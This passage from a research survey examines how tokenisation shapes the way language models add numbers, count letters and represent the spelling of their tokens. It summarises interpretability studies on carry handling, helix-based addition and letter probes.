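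This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only the first of Gemma's three passes. Gemma may well have a group for the ones digit on the pass that writes it. Replacing the hundreds group raised the probability of the inserted digit by about 90 percentage points. The researchers call this result somewhat trivial because the group contains most of the neurons. Gemma was also the only model in the study that uses single-digit tokens.

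### Column addition in a one-layer model

Researchers can follow the whole calculation when a very small network uses single-digit tokens. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. The model outputs a six-digit answer, highest digit first, as in 11111+22222=033333. Training used about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so the model could not have memorised them all.

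The model computes each digit of the answer largely separately. The training curves suggest this, because the error for each digit falls at a different rate. Starting at the equals sign, the attention heads move through the pairs of input digits from left to right, one pair per step. This makes two staircase patterns on an attention map, one for each input number.

At any step, the three heads look at three neighbouring columns. When the model works out the thousands digit, they supply the following information.

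| Head | Column | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Thousands | The last digit of the column's sum (ten possibilities) |
| Second | Hundreds | Whether the sum is at least 10, exactly 9, or lower (three possibilities) |
| First | Tens | Whether the sum is at least 10 (two possibilities) |

The feed-forward network then combines these into the answer digit. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez believe the network has memorised the right digit for each, though they did not prove this.

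They tested each head's role by replacing the head's output with its average. For sums without carries, removing the third head raised the loss (the model's error measure) from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Similar tests showed that the model uses nothing it computes before the equals sign. The whole calculation takes six steps, one for each answer digit.

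#### The rare failure

Three columns are not always enough to determine a digit, but they are in 00045 + 00055 = 000100. The ones column produces a carry, and the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry passes on to the hundreds column and makes that digit 1. The model handles this case because it has access to all three columns when it writes the hundreds digit.

In 00445 + 00555 = 001000, the carry starts in the ones column and has to pass through the tens and hundreds, which each add up to 9. The model computes the thousands digit from only the thousands, hundreds and tens columns. Whether the hundreds produce a carry depends on the tens, but without the carry from the ones, the tens add up to only 9, so the first head signals no carry. According to the published pseudocode, the model therefore writes 0 instead of 1.

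With random digits, the thousands column meets this pattern with probability 1/10 × 1/10 × 45/100, or about once in 220 sums, so a model with this flaw could easily score high on a test of random sums. Quirke and Barez predicted the failure from their analysis and then confirmed that it occurred, even though they had added more examples of such carries to the training data.

A second model used essentially the same method and had the same weakness, even though it was trained with a different random start, a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a slightly different answer format. Models trained on 10 and 15 digits showed the same staircase pattern.

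#### What a second layer adds

A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), describes a two-layer model that can resolve long chains of carries. The model classifies each column by whether its digits produce a carry, produce none, or add up to 9, in which case the column carries only if the column to its right does. It then combines these results from right to left.

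The two-layer model does much of this work before the equals sign. It classifies the hundreds column at the second number's hundreds digit, and the tens column one position later. By the equals sign, it can combine the results and determine the first digit of the answer. The extra positions that single-digit tokens provide help the two-layer model, but the one-layer model does not use them.

Other small models trained on a similar task learn a similar method. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) divides addition into four steps: adding the digits in each column, checking which sums reach 10, finding where the carries go, and adding them. In two-layer models, a particular part of the network carries out each step. The paper also reports suggestive evidence of the same steps in three fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr. All three are based on Llama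 or Mistral models with single-digit tokens.

### Adding whole numbers by rotation

If 27 and 48 are each one token, the input has no separate digits to add column by column. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B handle such sums. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% respectively.

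The researchers found that a number's vector has two kinds of structure. One part grows steadily with the number. The rest goes round in circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 all sit at the same point, so it encodes the last digit. A line and a circle together make a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use that name for the whole structure. They describe the vector for a number a as a matrix C times the following nine values:

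B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with one cosine and one sine for each T in 2, 5, 10, 100

The model can then add two numbers by rotation, summing their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, 27 sits at 252 degrees and 48 at 288 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 172.8 degrees, which add up to 270, the position of 75. The model therefore gets 75 without carrying a 1 from 7 + 8. The part that grows steadily makes it possible to distinguish 75 from 175. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm.

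In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer token.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector in one layer with the right number's vector. This raised the correct answer's score by at most 8.34. A reconstruction of the vector from only the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, while another nine-value compression that didn't assume circles raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore contains most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses for addition.

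The researchers suspect that the network performs the central step using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that computation. They also found weaker evidence for a helix representing the sum in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models, and they think this may be because Llama 3.1 has a different type of feed-forward network.

### How much of this comes from tokenisation?

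In these studies, models with digit tokens seem to use column addition, and models with whole-number tokens seem to use rotation. The models also differ in much more than their tokens, so tokenisation may not be what causes the difference in method.

| Study | Models | Number tokens | Training | Method found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and Barez | One layer | Single digits | Addition only | Column sums with carries |
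| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 6 to 8 billion parameters | Whole numbers | General text | Rotation |
| Baeumel and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion parameters | Whole numbers | General text | A neuron group for each digit |
| Baeumel and colleagues | 9 billion parameters | Single digits | General text | Mainly a group for the next digit |

The small digit-token models were trained only on addition, while the models that rotate numbers are thousands of times larger and were trained on general text. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect tokenisation to matter because Gemma 2 needs an extra procedure to combine digits. They also expect that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms.

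The Llama results show that using the same tokenisation doesn't imply using the same method. Llama 3 8B has separate neuron groups for each digit position, while its close relative Llama 3.1 8B, which splits numbers the same way, represents them as helices. The two accounts may describe the same process. A circle with period 10 encodes the ones digit, so neurons that respond to it would look like a group for that digit. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron in the ones group that responds to whether the result is even, which corresponds to a circle with period 2. The studies also used different problems, one with two-digit numbers and the other with three-digit numbers without carries.

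#### Experiments that change only the tokens

The strongest evidence that tokenisation itself matters comes from *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, in which Baeumel and colleagues compared small models with the same size, design and training problems. In the main experiment, the models output the ones digit first. By the equals sign, models that output one digit per token had computed only the ones digit, and a probe could read little or nothing about the tens and hundreds. In models that output the whole answer as one token, the probe could read all three digits by the last layer. This difference held however the tokeniser split the input, and it matches the difference between Gemma and Llama.

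How the input was tokenised made a clear difference when the models wrote the highest digit first. Both models in the table write one digit per token, and the probe was used to look for the later digits of the answer before the model had written any of it.

| Input tokens | Second answer digit | Third answer digit |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 29% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 69% | 56% |

Chance is about 10%. The model with whole-number inputs had computed much more of the answer in advance, although its output tokens were the same. Baeumel and colleagues' general claim that the output side determines what a model represents therefore holds better for the ones-first task than for the normal digit order. They also point out that large models use one tokeniser for input and output, so no one can separate the two effects in Llama or Gemma as they stand.

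#### The part training data plays

Rotation may come more from training on general text than from whole-number tokens. *Convergent Evolution* compares models with about 300 million parameters that all use Llama 3's tokeniser, in which every number up to 999 is one token. When a model was pre-trained on ordinary web text, a probe predicted a number's last digit from its embedding with a score of 85.4, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score fell to 28.8 when the researchers moved numbers between the training texts, so that the numbers no longer fitted their surroundings.

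When models were trained only on addition, however, with every number and answer as a single token, the last digit stayed unreadable, and the outcome depended on the optimiser and the random starting values. One model eventually learned to add new pairs of numbers, while another with the same optimiser never did. So a whole-number vocabulary isn't enough to produce a usable circle with period 10.

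Longer sums did produce it. With nine-digit numbers, each number takes up to three tokens, and the model has to compute every output token as

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

Here a and b are the matching input tokens, and "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. The last digit of c depends only on the last digits of a and b and the carry, so embeddings that make those digits easy to find are helpful. All the models trained on these sums developed the structure with either optimiser. Sums that fit in one token never exceed 999, so they don't require a remainder.

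The short sums were also less varied than the long ones, because only about 500,000 pairs of numbers have a sum below 1,000. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's comparison of two tokenisers, described earlier, used the same six-digit addition task for both.

The type of network also matters. When an LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, was trained on the same web text with the same tokeniser, the probe stayed near chance. The LSTM's embeddings still showed strong regular patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but so do simple counts of how often each number appears in the text. Such patterns alone are therefore no evidence that a model adds by rotation, which is why Kantamneni and Tegmark's interventions are stronger evidence than the circles.

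#### Size and model family

Larger models can overcome weaknesses that seem to come from the tokens. The one-layer adder fails on long chains of carries, but the two-layer adder solves them using the same single-digit tokens. Similarly, GPT-3.5 failed on misaligned digit groups, while GPT-4 had much less trouble with them using the same tokeniser.

GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B are similar in size and both received the numbers from 0 to 99 as single tokens, but GPT-J scored 80.5% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.0%. Llama 3.1 8B has somewhat more parameters, a different feed-forward design and different training data, any of which could explain the gap.

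Tokenisation most clearly affects how much of an answer a model must have ready at each step. There is much weaker evidence that it also determines whether the model adds column by column or by rotation. A fair test would compare two large models that differ only in their number tokens, using the same analysis at every step of the answer.

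## Is tokenisation the reason language models miscount letters?

In 2024 many language models gave the wrong answer to the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" The usual explanation is that they work with tokens instead of letters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry". To answer correctly, the model must have learned that "raw" contains one r and "berry" two. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) also attributes the failure to tokenisation. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the same explanation but treats the failure as a past problem.

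Tokenisation is only part of the reason. Multi-letter tokens seem to make it harder for a model to find a letter's position in a word. But models also miscount when every letter has its own token, and the number of tokens in a word is only weakly related to whether a model counts a letter in it correctly.

### Why counting needs a running total

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, begin with counting in general. To count the a's in "aababaa", a machine can keep a running total and update it at each letter: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5. An LSTM can do this because it passes its internal state from each token to the next. A transformer processes all positions in parallel and updates each position's vector only as it moves through the layers, so the number of successive updates is fixed, however long the string is.

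A transformer can get around this limit in principle. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over the seven letters, and the value vectors contain a 1 for each a and a 0 for each b, the average is 5/7. Multiplying by the length gives 5. For a string of n letters, however, the averages for consecutive counts differ by only 1/n, so the network needs more precision as strings get longer. Zhang, Cao and You mention theoretical work on transformers that count with hand-set weights, but ordinary training doesn't produce such weights.

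The model can also write a running total after each letter in its reasoning text before it answers, so every step gets a new forward pass.

None of this explains why models miscount the r's in "strawberry", which has only ten letters. Zhang, Cao and You expect a model of GPT-4's size to have enough layers to count that far internally. They suspect that the model often lacks accurate information about how many r's each token contains, so it would add up the wrong numbers even if it counted perfectly.

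### Forcing one letter per token

To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's, 1,000 for each range of lengths. They couldn't change the tokeniser, so they changed how the strings were formatted, much as Singh and Strouse did with commas in numbers. In a plain string such as abba, the tokeniser usually joins two to four letters into one token. Spaces or commas between the letters put them in separate tokens, but a letter often shares its token with the separator. Adding quotation marks as well, as in "a", "b", "b", "a", leaves each letter alone in its token.

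The table shows how often the model counted the a's correctly.

| Format | 10–20 letters, answer only | 10–20 letters, with reasoning | 30–40 letters, answer only | 30–40 letters, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Commas and quotation marks | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

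When the model wrote out its reasoning, single-letter tokens raised accuracy by 51 points on shorter strings and 54 points on longer ones. Without written reasoning, they raised it by 21 points on shorter strings and hardly at all on longer ones. Single-letter tokens therefore helped little with long strings unless the model could also keep a written total.

The errors fit this account. With plain strings of 30 to 40 letters, every wrong answer was too low, as one would expect if the model overlooked letters inside larger tokens. With quotation marks, most wrong answers were too low by one to three.

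Other results show that tokenisation isn't the only influence on accuracy. In strings of 80 to 100 letters with quotation marks, GPT-4o mini counted z correctly 61.6% of the time but e only 51.9%, although both letters had their own tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the a's in the longer strings correctly 91.4% of the time with commas alone and 87.3% with quotation marks, compared with 50.6% in the plain string. Zhang, Cao and You suspect that the quotation marks made Claude's reasoning too long. They also told the models exactly what to write at each step, so the gains may be smaller when a model chooses its own method.

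### The case against tokenisation

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, came to the opposite conclusion. They asked models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o answered 82.4% correctly and Llama 3 34.6%. For the open models, Xu and Ma then changed the tokeniser's output to split the word into single-character tokens, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Accuracy stayed about level or fell. Asking the models to reason worked much better, and GPT-4o then got every question right.

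The forced split is a weaker test than it looks, because a subword model is rarely trained on ordinary words split into single-letter tokens, so the letters appear in an unfamiliar form. The basic question also didn't ask for reasoning, and Zhang, Cao and You found that separating the letters helps much less without it. Still, the result shows that making the letters visible isn't enough.

Fu and colleagues looked for properties of words that are associated with counting errors. They asked eight models to count each letter in each of 10,000 words, and marked a word as wrong if any count was wrong. The best model, GPT-4o, failed on 17% of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half. The table shows how closely errors were related to each property, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

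| Property of the word | Correlation with errors, across the eight models |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that tokenisation is not the main cause of miscounting, and that models recognise letters but struggle to count the ones that recur. Their prompt may have added some errors, because it included a worked example for "strawberry" that, as printed, leaves out the t.

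### Counting a letter and finding one

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026), the largest study of the question, tests counting characters separately from locating them. Uzan and Pinter took 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a collection of ordinary text, with equal numbers of each length. They tested seven models on four tasks and asked for only a number, without reasoning. They left the strings unchanged because adding separators would lengthen the input and make it less like the training text.

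The last four columns of the table show how GPT-4o's accuracy varied with properties of the question. A negative correlation means accuracy fell as the property increased.

| Task | Average accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77% | 89% | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.01 | |
| Count the different letters | 48% | 66% | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.11 | |
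| Find a letter's first position | 44% | 65% | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| Find a letter's last position | 32% | 63% | −0.18 | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.26 |

GPT-4o's accuracy in counting a given letter depended most on how often the letter occurred, and the number of tokens made no difference. The average correlations with accuracy over all seven models follow the same order, at −0.05 for the number of tokens, −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for how often the letter occurred.

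In the location tasks, the length of the token containing the letter had the strongest influence on GPT-4o's performance. One would expect this if tokenisation hides the letters inside a token, because a longer token has more places where the letter could be. The relation was weaker in some other models. For questions about the last position, it almost disappeared in GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, which answered only 21% and 16% correctly.

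Accuracy may fall as the correct count rises because models tend to answer "1", not because they lose track. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model with this habit will be wrong mainly on the letters that repeat. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small Gemma and Qwen models gave a fixed answer, usually 1, in the great majority of cases, and that the models it tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The models in CharBench also tended to count too low.

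The number of tokens in a word is also a poor measure of how much of its spelling the tokeniser hides. Longer words have more tokens and are harder to process. But among words of the same length, those with more tokens have shorter ones, which reveal more of the spelling. These effects could cancel out, so a near-zero correlation between token count and accuracy doesn't show that tokenisation has no effect on counting.

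### English words against random strings

Comparing English words with random strings of the same length changes the tokens but not the length. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on English words and random strings of matching lengths. Tokenisers learn their pieces from real text, so they tend to split random strings into shorter pieces. The English words averaged 3.169 characters per token and the random strings 1.892.

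The researchers compared accuracy on English and on random strings for each of 197 combinations of model, task and prompt. The difference was statistically significant in 25 comparisons, and in 23 of those the models were more accurate on the random strings. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, they should have been more accurate on English.

Because the samples were matched for length, this is fairly good evidence for a tokenisation effect, though not every model shows it. With four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B gave the correct length for 97.0% of random strings and 79.0% of English words. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B did better on English words, with 75.5% correct compared with 64.0% for random strings. Random strings also repeat letters less often than English words, which may make them easier to spell out.

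In the same study, when models gave the length of an English word without examples or reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Larni and colleagues attribute the decline to tokenisation, but words with more tokens are also longer, so we can't separate the effect of tokenisation from that of length using this trend alone.

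The models gave the right length for 43 of 44 one-token words, although a single token shows none of its letters separately. This seems to count against the idea that models miscount only because tokens hide letters, but the models may have learned the lengths of common words such as "getter". They did better on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, but those random strings are usually shorter. A clean test would keep the number of letters fixed and vary only how they are split into tokens.

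The models recognised letters reliably. With four examples in the prompt, every model with at least 20 billion parameters was more than 96% accurate at identifying whether a string contained a given letter.

Extracting text by position was far harder. The models received a document of 200 to 500 words and had to return the characters between two numbered positions. With four examples, the best exact-match score was 6.75%, from GPT-OSS-20B, and no other model exceeded 0.5%. Tokenisation alone can't explain these low scores, because the models had to count through a long text as well as identify the letters inside each token. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, and models that reasoned could write at most 8,192 tokens, or fewer than four per character.

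### When every item is the same

Counting the items in a string such as "a, a, a, a" doesn't require a model to know the letters inside a longer word. Dai and Fan (2026) used such strings in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* to measure how far 205 models can count. They started with one item, added one at a time, and recorded whether each answer was exactly right.

They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact count. To find it, they try every possible cut in the record and choose the one that maximises

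c₁ ln p₁ + (n₁ − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n₂ − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

Here n₁ is the number of lengths tested up to the cut, c₁ is the number of exact answers among them, and p₁ = c₁/n₁. n₂, c₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for lengths beyond the cut. Accuracy must be above one half up to the cut and below one half after it. For example, if a model got 48 of the first 50 lengths right and one of the next ten, its capacity would be about 50. An occasional wrong answer at a short length hardly affects the result.

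In the measurements that ended because of wrong answers, the median capacity for exact counting was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Counting usually broke down abruptly, with accuracy typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth as long as the capacity. The table shows some models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
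|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 38 |

Newer models don't always count further, as the two versions of Claude Opus show. With reasoning, the median change in capacity across 77 models was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many output tokens.

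Dai and Fan attribute this to a lack of landmarks. A model can write down "40", but the fortieth "a" looks the same as the forty-first, so nothing in the text shows which "a" the count has reached. Claude Sonnet 5 can count only about 90 identical items, but it could follow a chain of 299 links in which each word pointed to the next. Each step in that chain had a name that the model could refer to in its reasoning.

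#### What the separator changes

The choice of separator can greatly affect how many letters a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 370 and 42.

Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 formats, each a combination of item and separator, to see whether token counts could explain such changes. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and format alone accounted for 6%. The rest came from formats affecting models differently and from chance. Within a model, the number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation.

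Among six open models that the researchers ran themselves, tokens per item explained 20% of the variation in how far the models counted. Separating items with spaces instead of commas halved the number of tokens per item, and all six models counted less far. The number of tokens doesn't show whether an item shares a token with its separator, so tokenisation may matter in ways this analysis misses.

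### Letter counting in newer models

The "strawberry" question is no longer a good test. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models answered it correctly by November 2025, but small changes to the question could still cause mistakes. Gemini, for example, failed when the word had an extra r and a distracting parenthesis followed. These are hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common the errors were. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself.

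Reasoning text usually helps with ordinary words because the model can spell them out. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reproduces a model's reasoning about "strawberrry", with an extra r. The model lists all eleven letters, finds r's at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, and gets the correct total of four. It then raises the possibility that the user meant "strawberry", and wrongly states that this word has two r's. Spelling had solved the tokenisation problem, but the model still used wrong information about the familiar word.

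SyntaxBench tested Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly recent model of moderate size, on word length. With four examples and reasoning, the model gave the correct length of every English word and every random string. Without reasoning, it scored 96.5% on English words and 99.5% on random strings. But reasoning lowered its accuracy on palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%.

A model that can run code can avoid the problem. When Xu and Ma asked coding models to write Python programs for their counting tasks, the programs gave the right answers.

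### Hidden letters or a lost count?

A limit on how far GPT-4o can count can't explain its letter-counting errors in CharBench. The model's counting capacity for identical, separated letters was between 34 and 50, depending on the version. In CharBench it miscounted a given letter in about one string in ten, and none of those strings had more than ten characters.

Models may miscount letters because tokens hide them, but the need to pick out one letter among others could also explain the errors. GPT-4o mini had a capacity of about 25 when counting identical items. Yet without reasoning, it was right only 50.7% of the time on mixed strings of 10 to 20 a's and b's, even though each letter had its own token. Dai and Fan found a similar effect in their six open models, whose accuracy fell to between 10% and 48% when the items to be counted stood among others, even for counts well within the models'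 capacity.

Tokenisation most clearly affects how well models find a letter's position in a word and how well they count letters in an unbroken string when they write out their reasoning. There is also fairly good evidence that it affects how well they judge a word's length. Models have a separate limit on counting, which appears in long rows of identical items even when tokenisation hides none of them. Tokenisation is probably part of the reason models miscount a letter in an ordinary word such as "strawberry", but no experiment has yet separated its effect from the difficulty of selecting and adding up the right letters in a single forward pass.

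## What do subword models know about the letters inside their tokens?

The input to a subword model doesn't list the letters in a token, yet many models can spell their tokens. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, had Llama 3 8B spell single tokens of at least five letters, and it got every letter right for 94.4% of them. The model must have learned these spellings in training, so when it miscounts letters, it may be failing to use what it has learned.

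### Reading letters from a token's vector

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, looked for spelling information in token embeddings by training a separate probe for each letter. The probe for "a", for example, receives a token's embedding and predicts whether the token contains an "a". Half of the tokens in each dataset contained the letter, so guessing would score about 50%.

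The researchers kept forms of the same word, such as "walk" and "walked", together in either the training or the test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a related form it had seen in training. The reported F1 score, which penalises both missed letters and false alarms, was 93.7 with GPT-J's embeddings and 84.3 with GPT-2's. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on random vectors, and it scored close to 50.

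Those figures are probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that the figures seem to cover only the letter z. In Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown for GPT-J, the letters a, e, o and u score between 83 and 86. Token length can also inflate the results, because long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can beat chance from length alone. When Sato and Sasano gave the tokens with and without the letter the same mix of lengths, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J and from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2, which is still far above chance.

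### How spelling gets into the vectors

Kaushal and Mahowald found that the probe did at least as well on rare tokens as on common ones. This suggests that models don't learn which letters are in a token mainly from text that spells words out, as in "t h e". If they did, the probe should do best on common tokens.

Models may learn spelling partly because the same word can split in many ways. With a space in front, "dictionary" is one GPT token. Without the space it becomes "d" and "ictionary", the plural can become "diction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". A model that has learned the letters in its tokens can relate these pieces, including splits it has never seen. By one estimate, a long word and its variants have more than 200 different splits in a sixth of the Pile, a large collection of text.

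To test the idea, they trained simple word vectors on text in which some words were split at random. The probe's score rose from 63.2 with GPT-J's normal tokeniser to 66.0 when 5% of words were split this way, then fell to 62.3 at 50%. The result is only suggestive, because the gain is small and the test used word vectors rather than a language model.

Grammar is another source of information about letters. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that represents a token as an adverb has a good clue that it contains a y. A probe given only grammatical information scored 61.2, compared with 49.7 for its control.

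Sato and Sasano separated such sources by changing the training text. They trained nanoGPT, a small twelve-layer model, on about 13 billion tokens of web text and on two altered versions of it. The table shows how accurately a probe then identified the letters in a token.

| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| A fixed random string for each subword | 53.8% | 50.0% |
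| A new random letter for every letter | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The second version keeps the grammar and meaning of the sentences but makes each word's spelling unrelated to either. Accuracy fell by 12.9 points with subwords and 11.2 points with whole words, so the link between form and meaning matters a good deal.

The third version has no spelling regularities, so Sato and Sasano expected about 50%. Subword tokens still gave 58.2%, and the excess has to come from the tokeniser. If the tokeniser learned early on to merge b and c, it will usually join them wherever they meet, so a token ending in b will rarely come before a token starting with c. This is true of all tokens that end in b, and a model can predict the next token better if their vectors reflect it.

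The researchers checked this explanation with a tokeniser whose vocabulary contained every string of one to three letters. On scrambled text, the probe reached 62.4% accuracy. They then replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which destroyed the pattern at the boundaries, and accuracy fell to 50.1%.

English spelling also limits which letters can follow each other, and "ck", for example, rarely starts a word. To measure this effect without merge rules, Sato and Sasano cut words into groups of three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe reached 80.3% on pieces from inside words but only 50.1% on pieces that start a word. They conclude that the letters before a piece reveal much of its spelling. The chance-level result for first pieces is odd, though, since those pieces also limit which letters can come next.

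With ordinary byte-pair encoding, first pieces of up to three letters reached 75.3%, and the researchers attribute the 25-point difference to merge rules. Some of the difference may instead come from meaning, because a token such as "the" is usually a whole word under byte-pair encoding, but under the three-letter scheme it is also the start of "therefore".

Words with similar spellings can also have related meanings, like "slip" and "slide" or "grab" and "grip". Sato and Sasano tested this on the model with whole-word tokens. When the letter before the target letter was never the same in the probe's training and test words, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. Removing endings such as "-ed" and "-ly" from the model's training text lowered it by the same amount. All these experiments were in English and used small models, and larger models may rely on other clues.

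### A breakthrough in the later layers

To spell a word, a model needs its letters in order, so Hiraoka and Inui trained probes to predict which of the 26 letters is at each of the first five positions. For Llama 3 8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the embedding identified the first letter with more than 80% accuracy, but its accuracy fell steadily for later letters. This is compatible with Kaushal and Mahowald's results, because a vector can encode that a token contains an "e" without encoding where it is.

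Next, they probed the models during spelling. After the prompt "token: t o", for example, the next letter should be k, and they tested at every layer whether a probe could read the k from the vector at the last position. Accuracy was fairly good in the early layers, dipped in the middle, and then jumped at what they call the breakthrough layer, which in Llama 3 8B came a little before the halfway point. In the final layers, the probe was almost perfect for every letter position.

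Part of this rise is expected because the last layers must represent the letter the model is about to write, and the letters it has already written help to predict that letter. Hiraoka and Inui therefore looked for two other signs of a change at the same depth.

The first was in the feed-forward neurons. They scored each neuron by how much its activation contributed to the probability P of the correct letter:

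score = (w/20) × Σ ∂P/∂w, with the slope taken at w/20, 2w/20 and so on up to w

The neurons that mattered for most tokens formed two clusters, one in the middle layers, roughly where the breakthrough occurs, and one near the end. In Llama 3 8B, switching off the 100 most influential neurons for the first or second letter had little effect on accuracy, while switching off those for later letters lowered it more.

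The other sign was that, in three of the four models, attention to the original token peaked exactly at the breakthrough layer. This suggests that these models retrieve the token's letters by attending to it at that layer, although the match alone doesn't prove it. The exception was Amber-6.7B, whose embeddings contained little spelling information and which spelled only 58.9% of its tokens correctly.

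#### Stored letters and letters on request

A probe at the end of a prompt can't show whether the model had stored a letter with the word or worked it out because of the question. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues distinguished these possibilities in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They placed one probe on the word itself in a sentence with no question (*The word "cat" appears in this sentence*) and another at the end of a question (*The last letter of the word "cat" is*). They then subtracted from each result the best score achievable from simple clues such as the word's length.

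In every model, the probe could read the first, last and most frequent letters from the word alone. About 70% of this information was already in the embedding. That seems to be more than Hiraoka and Inui found, but their test left out short words and words split into several tokens, whose last token may be a short, common ending.

Asking the question added information in the later layers, and added more in larger models. The table gives the probe's accuracy for the last letter, in percentage points above the accuracy achieved with the simple clues.

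| Model | On the word, no question | At the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.7 | 25.7 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 34.4 | 43.4 |

In the small model, some of the stored information about letters doesn't reach the place where the model has to answer, while in the large one a probe can read more there than on the word itself. Unlike with letters, the probe could read almost nothing about word length on the word beyond the simple clues, but at the end of a question with three solved examples it scored 38.3 points above them. The model seems to work out the length only when the prompt calls for it. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the late signal comes from new computation or from a change of format that makes existing information easier to read.

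### Why large vocabularies delay learning

Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, studied when a model learns the letters in its tokens. They trained models with about 10 million parameters on 19 artificial tasks. Seven involve whole words, such as reversing their order, and twelve involve characters, such as deleting every r or reversing the whole string.

The multi-letter tokens were random strings of four, six or eight letters, and vocabularies ranged from 256 to 32,768 entries. When a task changed a letter in a word, the tokeniser split the altered word into single characters. The model could therefore learn which letters a token contains only by comparing the tasks' inputs and outputs.

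The models learned the word tasks easily. On the character tasks, accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly, and the rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens. The researchers counted only exact answers as correct, which can make gradual progress look sudden, but they argue that less strict measures shift at the same points.

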